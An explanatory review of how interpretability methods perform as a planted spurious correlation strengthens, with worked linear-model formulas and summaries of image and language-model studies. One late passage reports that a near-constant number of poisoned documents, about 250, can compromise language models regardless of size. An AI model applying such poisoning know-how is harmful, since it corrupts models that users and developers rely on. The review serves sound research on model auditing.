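# How interpretability conclusions degrade as spurious correlation strength increases

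## The experiment: a target, a planted confound and a chosen correlation between them

Interpretability methods are techniques for finding out what a trained machine-learning model bases its outputs on, or what information it holds internally. Researchers test these methods on data where they already know the right answer. In one common design, they plant an irrelevant property in the data, choose how strongly it correlates with the property of interest, and check whether the method still gives the right answer as the correlation increases. Auditors use interpretability methods to look for such irrelevant properties in real models, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still lists detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for current methods.

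In a simple version of this design, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (*Right for the Wrong Reason*, 2023) trained classifiers to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. Depending on the run, they pasted a hospital tag into the lower left corner of 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the images of patients with the condition, and they left all other images untagged. A classifier can do well on such data by using the heart, the tag or both. The test images carried tags at the same rate as the training images, so the classification score could not show which of these a classifier used. The score rose with the share of tagged images and came close to its maximum at 100%.

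The enlarged heart is the target, the property that the model or the interpretability method should pick up. The tag is the confound, a different property that correlates with the target in some dataset. An untagged image of an enlarged heart is a counterexample, because only one of the two properties is present. Reliance is how much an output changes when one property of the input changes and the others stay fixed. To measure reliance on the tag, one pastes it onto an untagged image and compares the predictions before and after.

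The tag imitates a real case. In a 2018 study of pneumonia detection across three American hospitals, Zech and others found that their model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) uses this case to argue that "spurious" in machine learning usually expresses a judgement about what a model ought to use, and seldom a formal causal claim. "Confound" is also a loose term here, because a confounding variable strictly causes two others, and a pasted tag causes neither the disease nor its label. In an example from *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023), the confounder is a person's place of residence, which affects both their race and their education. Definitions also differ on how strong a spurious correlation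 may be. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires the spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that even a correlation of one can be spurious. This objection applies here, because at 100% the tag predicts the label perfectly and is still not a sign of heart disease.

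Researchers have run experiments of this kind on several families of methods. Attribution maps score each pixel or word of the input by its contribution to the output. The other families work on activations, the numbers that a model's internal layers compute for a given input. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from activations, and its success measures how decodable the concept is. A concept vector is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept, and researchers test its importance by moving the activations along it and watching the output. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Concept removal deletes a concept from the activations, and a resulting fall in the model's accuracy can count as evidence that the model used the concept.

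### Planted ground truth

To show that an interpretability method is wrong, an experimenter needs to know from another source what the model relies on. Natural data rarely reveal this, and auditors who already knew which artifacts a model relies on would not need the method. Planting a confound solves only part of the problem, because the experimenter controls what is in the data but the model may still ignore the confound. For example, a classifier could learn to recognise enlarged hearts and disregard the tag even when every sick patient has one.

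Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore measured how much a model relied on a planted artifact before they tested any explanation method. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the images of one class and trained a model on the result. Then they added the same artifact to clean images that the model had assigned to other classes. Their "spurious score" is the share of these images that the model then assigns to the artifact's class. They counted models scoring above 0.85 as relying on the artifact and models scoring below 0.1 as not relying on it. These thresholds identify the clear cases but leave a model with a score of 0.5 unclassified, and a gradual increase in correlation may produce such models.

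Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, instead forced models to rely on the planted feature. They first scrambled the labels of a two-class image set, keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% at r = 0.5. They then altered the images according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to one class. Any model whose expected accuracy exceeds this maximum must use the alteration. They trained 100 bird classifiers this way with r = 0.5, and 70 exceeded 95% test accuracy.

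Zhou and colleagues had found that weaker constructions can fail. Adebayo and others published a dataset of dogs and birds in 2020 in which each animal had its own kind of background, and they treated the background as the only correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on these images and got high accuracy with the foreground alone, the background alone and both together. They also point out that a missing mark can be evidence. If half of the sick patients and none of the healthy ones have a tag in the corner of their image, and the two groups are equally large, an empty corner lowers the probability of disease from one half to one third. An attribution map that highlights the empty corner may then be correct.

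The scrambling is a drawback for anyone who wants to trace errors across a range of correlations. At r = 0.5 the bird carries no information about the new label, so the target is no longer an alternative to the confound during training. This makes the right answer clear, but it does so by removing the situation in which the answer would be hard to determine.

Experimenters can also create a model that does not use the confound at all. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained a text classifier only on examples in which the confound had a single value, which left no correlation to learn. Where they could edit the text, they also checked reliance on the confound directly. In a synthetic task, the target was whether the text contained a number word and the confound was sentence length. They changed the length and recorded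 the shift in predicted probability.

All these checks edit the input or control the training data. Other studies check their answers by editing activations, which is riskier. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a model in which one direction of the activation space separates inputs by some feature, while another direction steers the output. A search method such as Distributed Alignment Search can route an intervention through both directions, making it seem that the model implements the feature. Editing the input avoids this error because the unmodified model does all the computing.

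### Three scales for the strength of the correlation

Studies state the strength of a planted correlation on different scales, so the same number can describe quite different data. Kumar and colleagues use the agreement rate κ, the share of examples in which a two-valued confound matches a two-valued target. It is 0.5 for unrelated properties and 1 for properties that always go together. The correlation strength ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 0 and 1 in those two cases. Contamination p is the share of positive examples that carry the confound when no negative example does, as with the hospital tag.

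A single formula connects them. Suppose that positive and negative examples are equally common, and that the confound appears in a share a of the positives and a share b of the negatives. Writing m = (a + b)/2 for its overall frequency,

ρ = (a − b) / (2√(m(1 − m))).

In a two-sided design, the share of positives with the confound equals the share of negatives without it, so b = 1 − a and m = 0.5. The agreement rate κ then equals a, and the formula reduces to ρ = 2κ − 1. A feature that appears in 10% of positive and 90% of negative examples has ρ = −0.8, and one that appears in 80% and 20% has ρ = 0.6. In a one-sided design, a = p and b = 0, which gives ρ = √(p/(2 − p)). The table applies this to the five settings of the X-ray experiment, assuming equal numbers of sick and healthy patients.

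| Contamination p | Agreement rate κ in the one-sided design | Correlation strength ρ | κ of a two-sided design with the same ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tagging a fifth of the sick patients produces a third of the maximum correlation. The value also depends on how common the disease is. If only one patient in ten is sick, ρ is about 0.43 at 20% contamination and about 0.69 at 50%. The coefficient also doesn't show which kinds of counterexample the data contain. In the one-sided design, every counterexample is an untagged sick patient. No healthy patient has a tag, so the rule that a tag means disease has no exceptions in the training data.

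The meaning of ρ varies between papers, so it needs checking in each one. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses ρ both for the correlation between two concepts in the training text and for the correlation between a feature's activation and a concept, which is how it scores a method. The concepts include a sentiment with three values and a subject domain with four, so 2κ − 1 does not apply. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019), which introduced a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, ρ = 1 means complete bias and ρ = 0.1 means none, because with ten digits, chance produces one match in ten. This ρ therefore behaves like an agreement rate rather than a correlation coefficient.

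Other benchmarks report the correlation differently. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) describes the Spurious-Motif benchmark for graphs, which has a factor b with a neutral value of 1/3 and training values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For K classes, a symmetric design and a matching share b, (Kb − 1)/(K − 1) converts these values to a scale from 0 to 1 and equals 2κ − 1 when K is 2. The three graph settings become 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) instead reports the share of counterexamples, at 0.5, 1, 2 and 5%. If the counterexamples are spread evenly over the other classes, even the 5% setting is about 0.94 on the common scale. The coloured digits start higher still, with a matching share of 0.99. Benchmarks like these last two cover only the top of the range, so they cannot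 show the correlation strength at which an error begins.

### Three places where the correlation can sit

The same ρ can also describe different experiments, depending on which dataset contains the correlation. The correlation may be in the model's training data, in the data used to fit the interpretability method, or in the data used to evaluate that method.

When the correlation is in the model's training data, changing its strength can also change what the model relies on. A classifier trained with more tags may rely more on them, and an attribution map that highlights the tag more strongly is then correct. Counting errors therefore requires measuring reliance again at every correlation setting. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, did this with OpenFlamingo-4B, a model that takes images and text.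 They fine-tuned it on simple drawings that varied in eight pairs of features, such as square against circle, at five correlation settings. They then measured reliance on 200 test images in which all four combinations of the two features were equally common. Scores from their concept-vector method, Visual Concept Ranking, had a correlation of 0.53 with measured reliance over the whole experiment. The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs, but the two pairs that concerned position in the image showed no significant positive relation.

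When the correlation is in the data used to fit the method, the model and the correct conclusions about it stay fixed, so any change in the results comes from the method. Kumar and colleagues froze a clean classifier and varied κ in the examples given to a concept-removal procedure. The procedure should not have changed the classifier's accuracy at any κ, so any loss of accuracy was the procedure's error. Mueller and colleagues froze two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain. To plant a correlation, they oversampled sentences that combined, for example, positive sentiment with science. They trained probes and sparse autoencoders on the activations for these sentences and tested them on 1,007 sentences without the correlation. A feature that represented "positive or scientific" would score lower on this test.

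Without an uncorrelated test set, a wrong answer can look correct. A probe that responds only to the confound reaches an accuracy of κ on data with agreement rate κ, so at κ = 0.95 it looks excellent. Correlation in the evaluation data can also produce a false finding about a model that has no fault. Janizek and colleagues describe an auditor who examines a pneumonia model with images from a single hospital, where a marker in the corner often accompanies the disease. The model uses only the lungs, but its predictions still correlate with the marker across these images, so a method that correlates image content with predictions reports the marker as important.

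They tested a more extreme version of this case. In training, one feature always matched the label, while the other correlated with it at ρ = −0.8, so its presence suggested the negative class. In the evaluation images, the second feature's correlation was ρ = 0.6. A purely correlational baseline identified the direction of that feature's effect correctly in 18% of 60 runs, compared with 92% for Visual Concept Ranking, which uses the model's activations and gradients. They deliberately chose this reversal to be hard for the baseline. When training and evaluation data had similar correlations, the baseline's scores tended to match measured reliance slightly better than those of Visual Concept Ranking.

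A single experiment can set p in more than one of these places. The X-ray study uses the same p in its training and test images, as would happen if a hospital tested a model on its own patients. This makes the design realistic, but one can learn little from accuracy alone about how much the model relies on the confound.

### Gradual, sudden and already-present error

Degradation is gradual if a method's error grows steadily as the correlation rises, and sudden if the error stays low over most of the range and then climbs within a narrow part of it. If degradation is gradual, an auditor should discount the method's answer even under mild confounding. If it is sudden, the method would be safe to use on most datasets, provided the auditor can identify the few on which it is unreliable.

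The shape of a curve depends on its horizontal axis, so "gradual" and "sudden" are best understood as describing a curve plotted against ρ. In their causal setting, Reddy and colleagues instead measure confounding as twice the mutual information between two properties, where mutual information is how much knowing one property reduces uncertainty about the other. For a balanced two-valued pair, κ = 0.75 lies halfway up the scale of ρ but at only 19% of the maximum information, and κ = 0.9 lies at 53%. An error that rises in a straight line against ρ would therefore rise steeply and then flatten against information. Plotting the share of counterexamples on a logarithmic axis stretches the last few per cent before complete correlation, which can make an abrupt failure look smooth.

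The number of counterexamples matters as well as their share. With balanced properties, ρ = 0.9 leaves one counterexample in twenty. That is 20 images in a training set of 400, the size Janizek and colleagues used, but 20,000 sentences in a corpus of 400,000. Two experiments with the same ρ may therefore give a method very different chances to distinguish the target from the confound.

Some methods err even when there is no correlation. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps can indicate dependence on an artifact in models whose spurious score is below 0.1. Sun and colleagues found that maps from Guided Backpropagation, which are built from the gradient of the output, gave the tag about the same weight whether or not the training data had contained tags. That comparison is imperfect because they scored only images whose prediction flipped when the tag was added or removed, and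 some weight on the tag may be deserved in those images even at p = 0. Mueller and colleagues report a related failure for sparse autoencoders. When they changed the activation of one concept's best feature, unrelated concepts also shifted, in much the same pattern at ρ = 0.1 as at 0.9. If the test had started at 0.9, readers might have concluded that correlation caused the failure, so a sweep needs a setting at or near zero.

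The experiment also needs closely spaced correlation settings where the curve bends. The X-ray experiment has no settings between ρ of about 0.82 and 1. Mueller and colleagues used 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and found that probes kept their quality up to 0.5 and degraded beyond it. The decline could have begun anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. Over that range, counterexamples for a balanced pair fall from one in four to one in twenty.

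## How a classifier divides its reliance between target and confound

Researchers have to measure how much a trained network relies on a confound at each correlation strength. For a small linear model, they can calculate this reliance exactly, and even there it changes gradually with correlation strength under some conditions and suddenly under others.

### Least squares with two noisy features

The small model comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), and later work on spurious correlations has often reused it. The target y is +1 or −1, each half the time. The confound a equals y with probability κ and −y otherwise, so ρ = 2κ − 1. The classifier receives a noisy reading of each:

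x_core = y + noise

x_conf = a + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance σ². In the X-ray experiment, x_core would be a reading of the heart and x_conf a reading of the corner where the tag sits. At σ² = 0.01, the readings of sick and healthy patients almost never overlap. At σ² = 1, they overlap a good deal, and a classifier that uses only x_core misclassifies 16% of patients.

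Least squares chooses the two weights that minimise the average squared difference between w_core·x_core + w_conf·x_conf and the target. With unlimited data, these weights solve two equations:

(1 + σ²)·w_core + ρ·w_conf = 1

ρ·w_core + (1 + σ²)·w_conf = ρ

On the left are the variance of each feature, 1 + σ², and the covariance between the features, ρ. On the right are their covariances with the target. The solution is

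w_core = (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

w_conf = ρσ² / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

and the ratio of confound weight to core weight is therefore

w_conf / w_core = ρσ² / (1 + σ² − ρ²).

The table gives this ratio for three noise levels. The values come from the formula, not from an experiment.

| ρ | κ | Counterexamples | Ratio at σ² = 0.01 | Ratio at σ² = 0.1 | Ratio at σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
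| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 | 0.007 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 1 in 10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 in 200 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With clean readings, the classifier gives the confound almost no weight until ρ passes 0.9, and then the weight rises sharply. With noisy readings, the confound's weight is more than a quarter of the core feature's at ρ = 0.5 and rises steadily as ρ increases.

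At ρ = 1, the two features are equally noisy measurements of the label, and averaging them halves the noise variance, so equal weights are best. Below ρ = 1, the confound sometimes points to the wrong label, and its weight depends on whether the noise reduction from averaging outweighs these errors. If the core feature is nearly exact, averaging removes little noise, and a few counterexamples are enough to keep the confound's weight near zero. For small σ², the ratio reaches one half when the share of counterexamples has fallen to about σ²/4, which is one example in 400 at σ² = 0.01. At σ² = 1, it reaches one half at ρ ≈ 0.73, where more than one example in eight is still a counterexample. As σ² grows without limit, the ratio approaches ρ, and the curve becomes a straight line.

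The classifier relies on the confound because doing so reduces its overall error. At σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the overall error rate falls from 16% to about 10%, although the error rate on the counterexamples rises from 16% to about 42%. In this case, an attribution map that gives the confound three quarters of the core feature's weight correctly describes the classifier.

As the correlation strengthens, error on counterexamples also rises later than the confound's weight. At σ² = 0.01 and ρ = 0.99, the confound has a third of the core feature's weight, yet the classifier gets practically every counterexample right because the remaining margin is about six times the noise. At ρ = 0.999, where one example in 2,000 is a counterexample, it gets about a tenth of the counterexamples wrong. Reliance on the confound therefore appears to increase more suddenly when measured by accuracy on counterexamples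 than when measured by the weights.

### Noise in the target feature and noise in the confound

The two readings need not be equally noisy. With separate variances the ratio becomes

w_conf / w_core = ρσ²_core / (1 + σ²_conf − ρ²).

The noise in the core feature multiplies the whole expression. If that noise is zero, the classifier gives the confound no weight at any ρ below 1, however clear the confound is. The noise in the confound appears only in the denominator, so it limits how high the ratio can rise.

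A pasted hospital tag looks the same in every image, so σ²_conf is close to zero, while heart size varies continuously and overlaps between sick and healthy patients. With σ²_core = 1 and σ²_conf = 0, the confound's weight overtakes the core feature's at ρ ≈ 0.62 and is almost five times as large at ρ = 0.9. Many planted-confound experiments similarly add a crisp artifact to a hard task. On this calculation, reliance on the artifact should grow early and gradually. If the same tag is added to an easy task, such as telling squares from circles, the classifier should rely on it little until the counterexamples have almost disappeared.

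Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, found something close to this in small neural networks. They generated points in a plane, using one binary label to set the horizontal position and another to set the vertical position. The two labels were dependent in a share β of the training data and independent in the rest. When the clusters of points were well separated, ordinarily trained networks stayed accurate on data with independent labels until β reached about 0.99. When the clusters overlapped, so that no boundary could classify every point correctly, accuracy depended much more on the number of training examples with independent labels.

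### Features that gain weight without any relation to the target

So far the noise in one feature has been unrelated to the noise in the other. In real inputs, the two features often share noise. An overexposed X-ray, for example, is too bright both over the heart and in the corner.

Suppose the brightness over the heart is y + d, where d is the exposure error, and the brightness of an empty corner is d alone. The corner contains no information about disease, but subtracting it from the heart reading leaves exactly y, so the best classifier gives the heart a weight of +1 and the corner a weight of −1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

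Shared noise also changes the two-feature model. If the noise terms have correlation r, the confound's weight is proportional to σ²(ρ − r), so it is zero when ρ = r and negative when ρ < r. With σ² = 1 and r = 0.5, the ratio of confound to core is −0.25 when the confound is unrelated to the target (ρ = 0), 0 at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.54 at ρ = 0.9. As ρ increases from 0, reliance on the confound therefore shrinks to zero before it grows. A correct attribution at ρ = 0 would give the confound a sizeable score, which a reader could easily mistake for a false positive.

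Haufe and others warned in 2014 that people who read the weights of linear models mistake suppressors for signs of the target. They proposed instead to report the covariance between each feature and the classifier's output, which is zero for the empty corner. But for a least-squares classifier, the covariance of x_conf with the output is always ρ times that of x_core, whatever the noise. At ρ = 0.8 and σ² = 0.01, this measure gives the confound 0.8 of the core feature's importance, although the classifier gives it 0.02 of the weight. The measures disagree because weights define importance by what the classifier uses, while covariances define it by what varies with the output. An explanation can be right in one sense and badly wrong in the other, and the gap is widest where the target is easy to read.

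### Max-margin classifiers and the scale of a feature

With unlimited data, rescaling a feature doesn't change a least-squares classifier's predictions. If the confound's values are five times larger, its weight is five times smaller and its influence stays the same. Scale does matter when a model has more features than training examples. Many different weightings then classify every training example correctly, and the scale of the features affects which one training finds.

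For linear classifiers trained with the usual logistic loss, that one is the max-margin classifier. It has the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that satisfy

y_i·(w · x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* why this rule favours features with a large variance. To produce an output of 1, a feature that takes the values +5 and −5 needs a weight of only 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the sum of squared weights, while a feature with the values +1 and −1 needs a weight of 1, which adds 1. They rewrite the sum as Σ v_k²/λ_k, where λ_k is the variance of the data along direction k and v_k is the classifier's weight after every direction has been rescaled to the same variance. The same v_k therefore adds less to the sum when the direction has a higher variance. Researchers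 call this preference simplicity bias because they count high-variance directions as simple.

The confound still predicts the wrong label on counterexamples. The classifier can correct these errors one at a time if the input also contains many irrelevant noise features, because each training example then has its own random pattern. Putting weight on that pattern corrects the output for that example and barely changes the output for others. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorising the example.

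The settings that Holstege and colleagues used in a simulation show how large the effect can be. They had 1,000 examples with κ = 0.9, σ² = 0.01, a confound scaled up by 5, and noise patterns with a squared length of about 400. Let u be the core feature's contribution to the output and t the confound's. The 900 matching examples fall short of the required output by 1 − u − t and the 100 counterexamples by 1 − u + t. Making up a shortfall s by memorising costs about s²/400. The total cost is then roughly

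u² + t²/25 + (900/400)(1 − u − t)² + (100/400)(1 − u + t)².

It is smallest at u ≈ 0.48 and t ≈ 0.41, so the confound has about 0.85 times the core feature's influence. Least squares gives a ratio of 0.02 for the same κ and σ². The approximation assumes far more noise features than examples and ignores the slight noise in the two main features. A curve that changes suddenly under least squares can therefore change early and gradually when the model has enough capacity to memorise and the confound is large.

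Holstege and colleagues propose whitening as a remedy. Whitening rotates and rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. It requires no knowledge of what the confound is. They prove that, when noise features outnumber examples and both numbers grow, the max-margin weights on whitened data converge to

w_core → (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

w_conf → ρσ² / (γ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²))

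where γ is the factor that scales up the confound. Apart from γ, which only undoes the scaling, these are the least-squares weights derived above. The match has a simple cause. After whitening, the quantity that the classifier minimises is the sum of the squared margins, and no margin may be smaller than 1. The minimum has every margin exactly equal to 1, which means that the output equals the target on every example, and that is a least-squares fit.

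The table above therefore also describes max-margin classifiers on whitened data. Whitening removes the reliance on the confound that comes from scale, but not the part that comes from noise in the target feature. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the confound's weight is still 0.76 times the core feature's.

On real data, the gains from whitening were uneven. Holstege and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the final activations of trained networks and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of target and confound the classifier handles worst. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs that mostly show water birds against water and land birds against land. It also helped significantly on CelebA, where the target is blond hair and the confound is gender. The change was not significant on MultiNLI, where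 the target is the logical relation between two sentences and the confound is a negation word. The MultiNLI classifier did shift to lower-variance directions, but negation words may not have been in the high-variance directions before whitening. In a related result, Kumar and colleagues proved that probes can use a confound even when the target feature alone would be enough.

A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied ridge regression, which is least squares with such a penalty. They proved that the penalty strength that minimizes ordinary test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. A weaker penalty than the one chosen by the usual tuning would therefore reduce that reliance.

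### Group proportions and model size

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues tested how reliance changes as models grow by training image networks of increasing width on CelebA. They gave the four combinations of hair colour and gender equal total weight in training. The narrowest network had a 25.6% error rate on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had lower average error, but their error rates on blond men, their worst group, were above 60%. On Waterbirds, worst-group error rose from 26.6% for the best small model to at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data.

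The equal weighting did not prevent this because a model that fits every training example has almost no loss left under any weighting, so the weighting no longer influences which solution it reaches. Under the least-squares formula, the confound would have received no weight, since equal weighting makes target and confound uncorrelated in the weighted data (ρ = 0).

To find out which properties of the data mattered, Sagawa and colleagues used synthetic data with 3,000 examples and κ = 0.9. Each example had 100 noisy copies of the core reading and 100 of the confound reading. Averaged over the copies, the noise variance was 1 for the core reading and 0.01 for the confound. At these settings, least squares without reweighting would give the confound about twice the weight of the core feature. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off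 at around 55%. When the confound readings were replaced with pure noise, larger models no longer did worse, which confirms that the large models had relied on the confound.

They then varied the agreement rate κ. At κ = 0.5, large models had a lower worst-group error than any of the small ones. As κ rose, increasing model size began to raise worst-group error, and this effect grew with κ. The effect occurred only when the confound reading was at least as clean as the core reading.

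Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to large models learning solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. A model that uses the confound has to memorise the counterexamples, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise every example that noise has pushed to the wrong side, which is a fixed share of the dataset. In the synthetic data with κ = 0.9, 10% of the examples are counterexamples and noise puts about 16% on the wrong side of the core feature, so using the confound requires less memorisation. The paper proves a version of this for max-margin classifiers, in which worst-group error is at least two thirds for large models and below one quarter for small ones. The proof requires κ of at least 0.9995, so the evidence for lower values is the simulation.

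The group sizes that Holstege and colleagues list give κ = 0.95 and ρ ≈ 0.87 for Waterbirds, but only κ ≈ 0.55 and ρ ≈ 0.31 for CelebA, because dark-haired people of both genders are common there. Yet only 1,387 of the 24,267 blond people in CelebA's training set are men, about 6%, and the wide networks failed on this group. An auditor who looked only at CelebA's overall correlation would therefore underestimate the confounding.

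Later work has limited the claim that larger models are worse. In 2023 Sreekumar and Boddeti found that the claim held when clusters overlapped and few independent examples were available. In another task, where the target had an exact but complicated boundary, larger networks relied on the confound less than smaller ones. Extra capacity seems to help when it lets a network find a clean rule for the target, and to hurt when noise makes a clean rule impossible and the network uses the capacity to memorise instead.

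### Patterns learned from a handful of examples

When the contamination p in the X-ray experiment is small, the tag explains little of the variation in the data, and its weight, measured per standard deviation, is small as well. But an experimenter who pastes the tag onto a single image asks a different question: how far does the prediction move when the tag is present? For the least-squares classifier with a noise-free tag, the answer, as a share of the full distance between the two classes, is

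σ² / (2(1 − p) + (2 − p)σ²)

where σ² is the noise in the core feature. With σ² = 1 this is 29% at p = 0.2, 40% at p = 0.5, 62% at p = 0.8 and 100% at p = 1. As p approaches zero it does not vanish but levels off at 25%. One tagged image can be enough, because least squares without a penalty sets the tag's weight to whatever makes that image fit exactly. At p = 0 the tag never appears and has no weight at all, so the curve jumps at the very bottom of the range. With σ² = 0.01 the jump is only 0.5%, and nearly all of the rise comes just before p = 1.

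Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, observed such a jump in trained networks. They used three standard image sets with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each, and added a small mark or a pattern of random pixel values to between 0 and 5,000 training images of one class. They then made the same addition to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a set amount. For the strongest random pattern, this count increased significantly with only one to three altered training images. Three images out of 50,000, all in one of ten equal classes, correspond to ρ ≈ 0.02.

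Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so the usual evaluation would not have revealed the new reliance. Yang and colleagues saw a similar effect with natural photographs. They removed one context, such as autumn scenes, from the training data, then put back a few images of it from a single class. In five of nine trials, ten images were enough to significantly increase how many other objects in that context the network assigned to that class.

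Their analysis of linear regression also gives a sharp transition at zero contamination if the pattern is strong compared with the noise in the same part of the input. Adding noise to the inputs and penalising large weights both reduced the effect in their networks, but neither removed it. They also found that networks with more parameters did not always learn rare patterns more easily, in contrast to the 2020 results on model size.

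Research on deliberate attacks has since extended this to language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents compromised models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The effect depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. A sweep over ρ or p can therefore miss the transition for a rare confound without exceptions, because it happens between zero and the first setting that most experimenters would try.

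### How predictive a feature is and how easy it is to use

Even at a fixed correlation, reliance depends on how easily a network can extract the confound from its input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated these two factors in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They define a feature's predictivity as the share of examples in which it points to the right label, and its availability as how easily a model can extract it. In their synthetic data, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and they varied the shortcut feature's predictivity between 0.5 and 0.9. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal by a constant.

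Some use of the shortcut is optimal whenever it carries extra information, so bias was measured as the trained network's reliance on each feature minus that of the best possible classifier. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was less predictive. Deeper networks showed more of this bias.

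Models without a nonlinear step were nearly unbiased, even though scale matters for linear classifiers in the max-margin result. This is probably because the two features in these data overlap between classes and there are no noise features to memorise examples with, so no linear classifier fits every example and the rule that picks the smallest weights never applies. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer showed the bias even on such data. Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference between linear and nonlinear models mathematically, for very wide two-layer networks and with some simplifying approximations.

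The same happened with images. Each image contained a square and a larger circle, and the colours of both shapes indicated the label. ResNet-18, a standard network, relied on the circle more than was optimal, even when the square predicted the label better. Two experiments that plant tags with the same ρ but different sizes can therefore produce different amounts of reliance, and correct attribution maps for the two would differ.

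Predictivity and availability are harder to separate after training. A follow-up, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), found that a shortcut's measured availability was higher when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the label. When two shortcuts were present, the measure could also miss the one that the network learned later. In Waterbirds, the second shortcut was that most of the birds are land birds.

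### Language models at partial and complete correlation

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, ran a controlled sweep of correlation strength in language models. They invented 20,000 people, each with a name, a birth city, an employer and other attributes, and trained models on short texts describing half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute. Otherwise, the researchers drew the attribute at random from all its possible values. This ρ is already on the common scale from 0 to 1, however many values the attribute can take.

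Wang and colleagues then asked the models about people who did not appear in the training texts. At high ρ, the answers tended to follow the surname. In the two-feature model, such a question has no core reading, so the surname is the only evidence and reliance on it should rise in proportion to ρ. A well-behaved model would decline to answer, and they tried to train the models to do so. As ρ increased, the models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about people they had been trained on. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

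Nobody knows the true ρ for existing models, so they estimated the strength of an association from how often two names occur in the same Wikipedia articles. In one example, they asked the model which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the correct answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Articles mentioning "computer scientist" overlapped about eight times as much with articles mentioning the wrong society as with articles mentioning the right one. Across many such questions, models including GPT-5 gave more confident and consistent answers when the association was stronger. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the sweep, because common names differ from rare ones in many other ways.

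The training method can matter as much as the strength of the correlation. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, with DPO, which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and KTO, which trains on single answers labelled good or bad. On one instruction-following task, the average accuracy of three Llama models after DPO was 0.401 at a spurious ratio of 10% and 0.371 at 90%. At 90%, accuracy was 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.399 after KTO, so the choice of method made a larger difference than the change in ratio did for DPO. Because the comparison covers only two ratios, it cannot show where between them the decline began.

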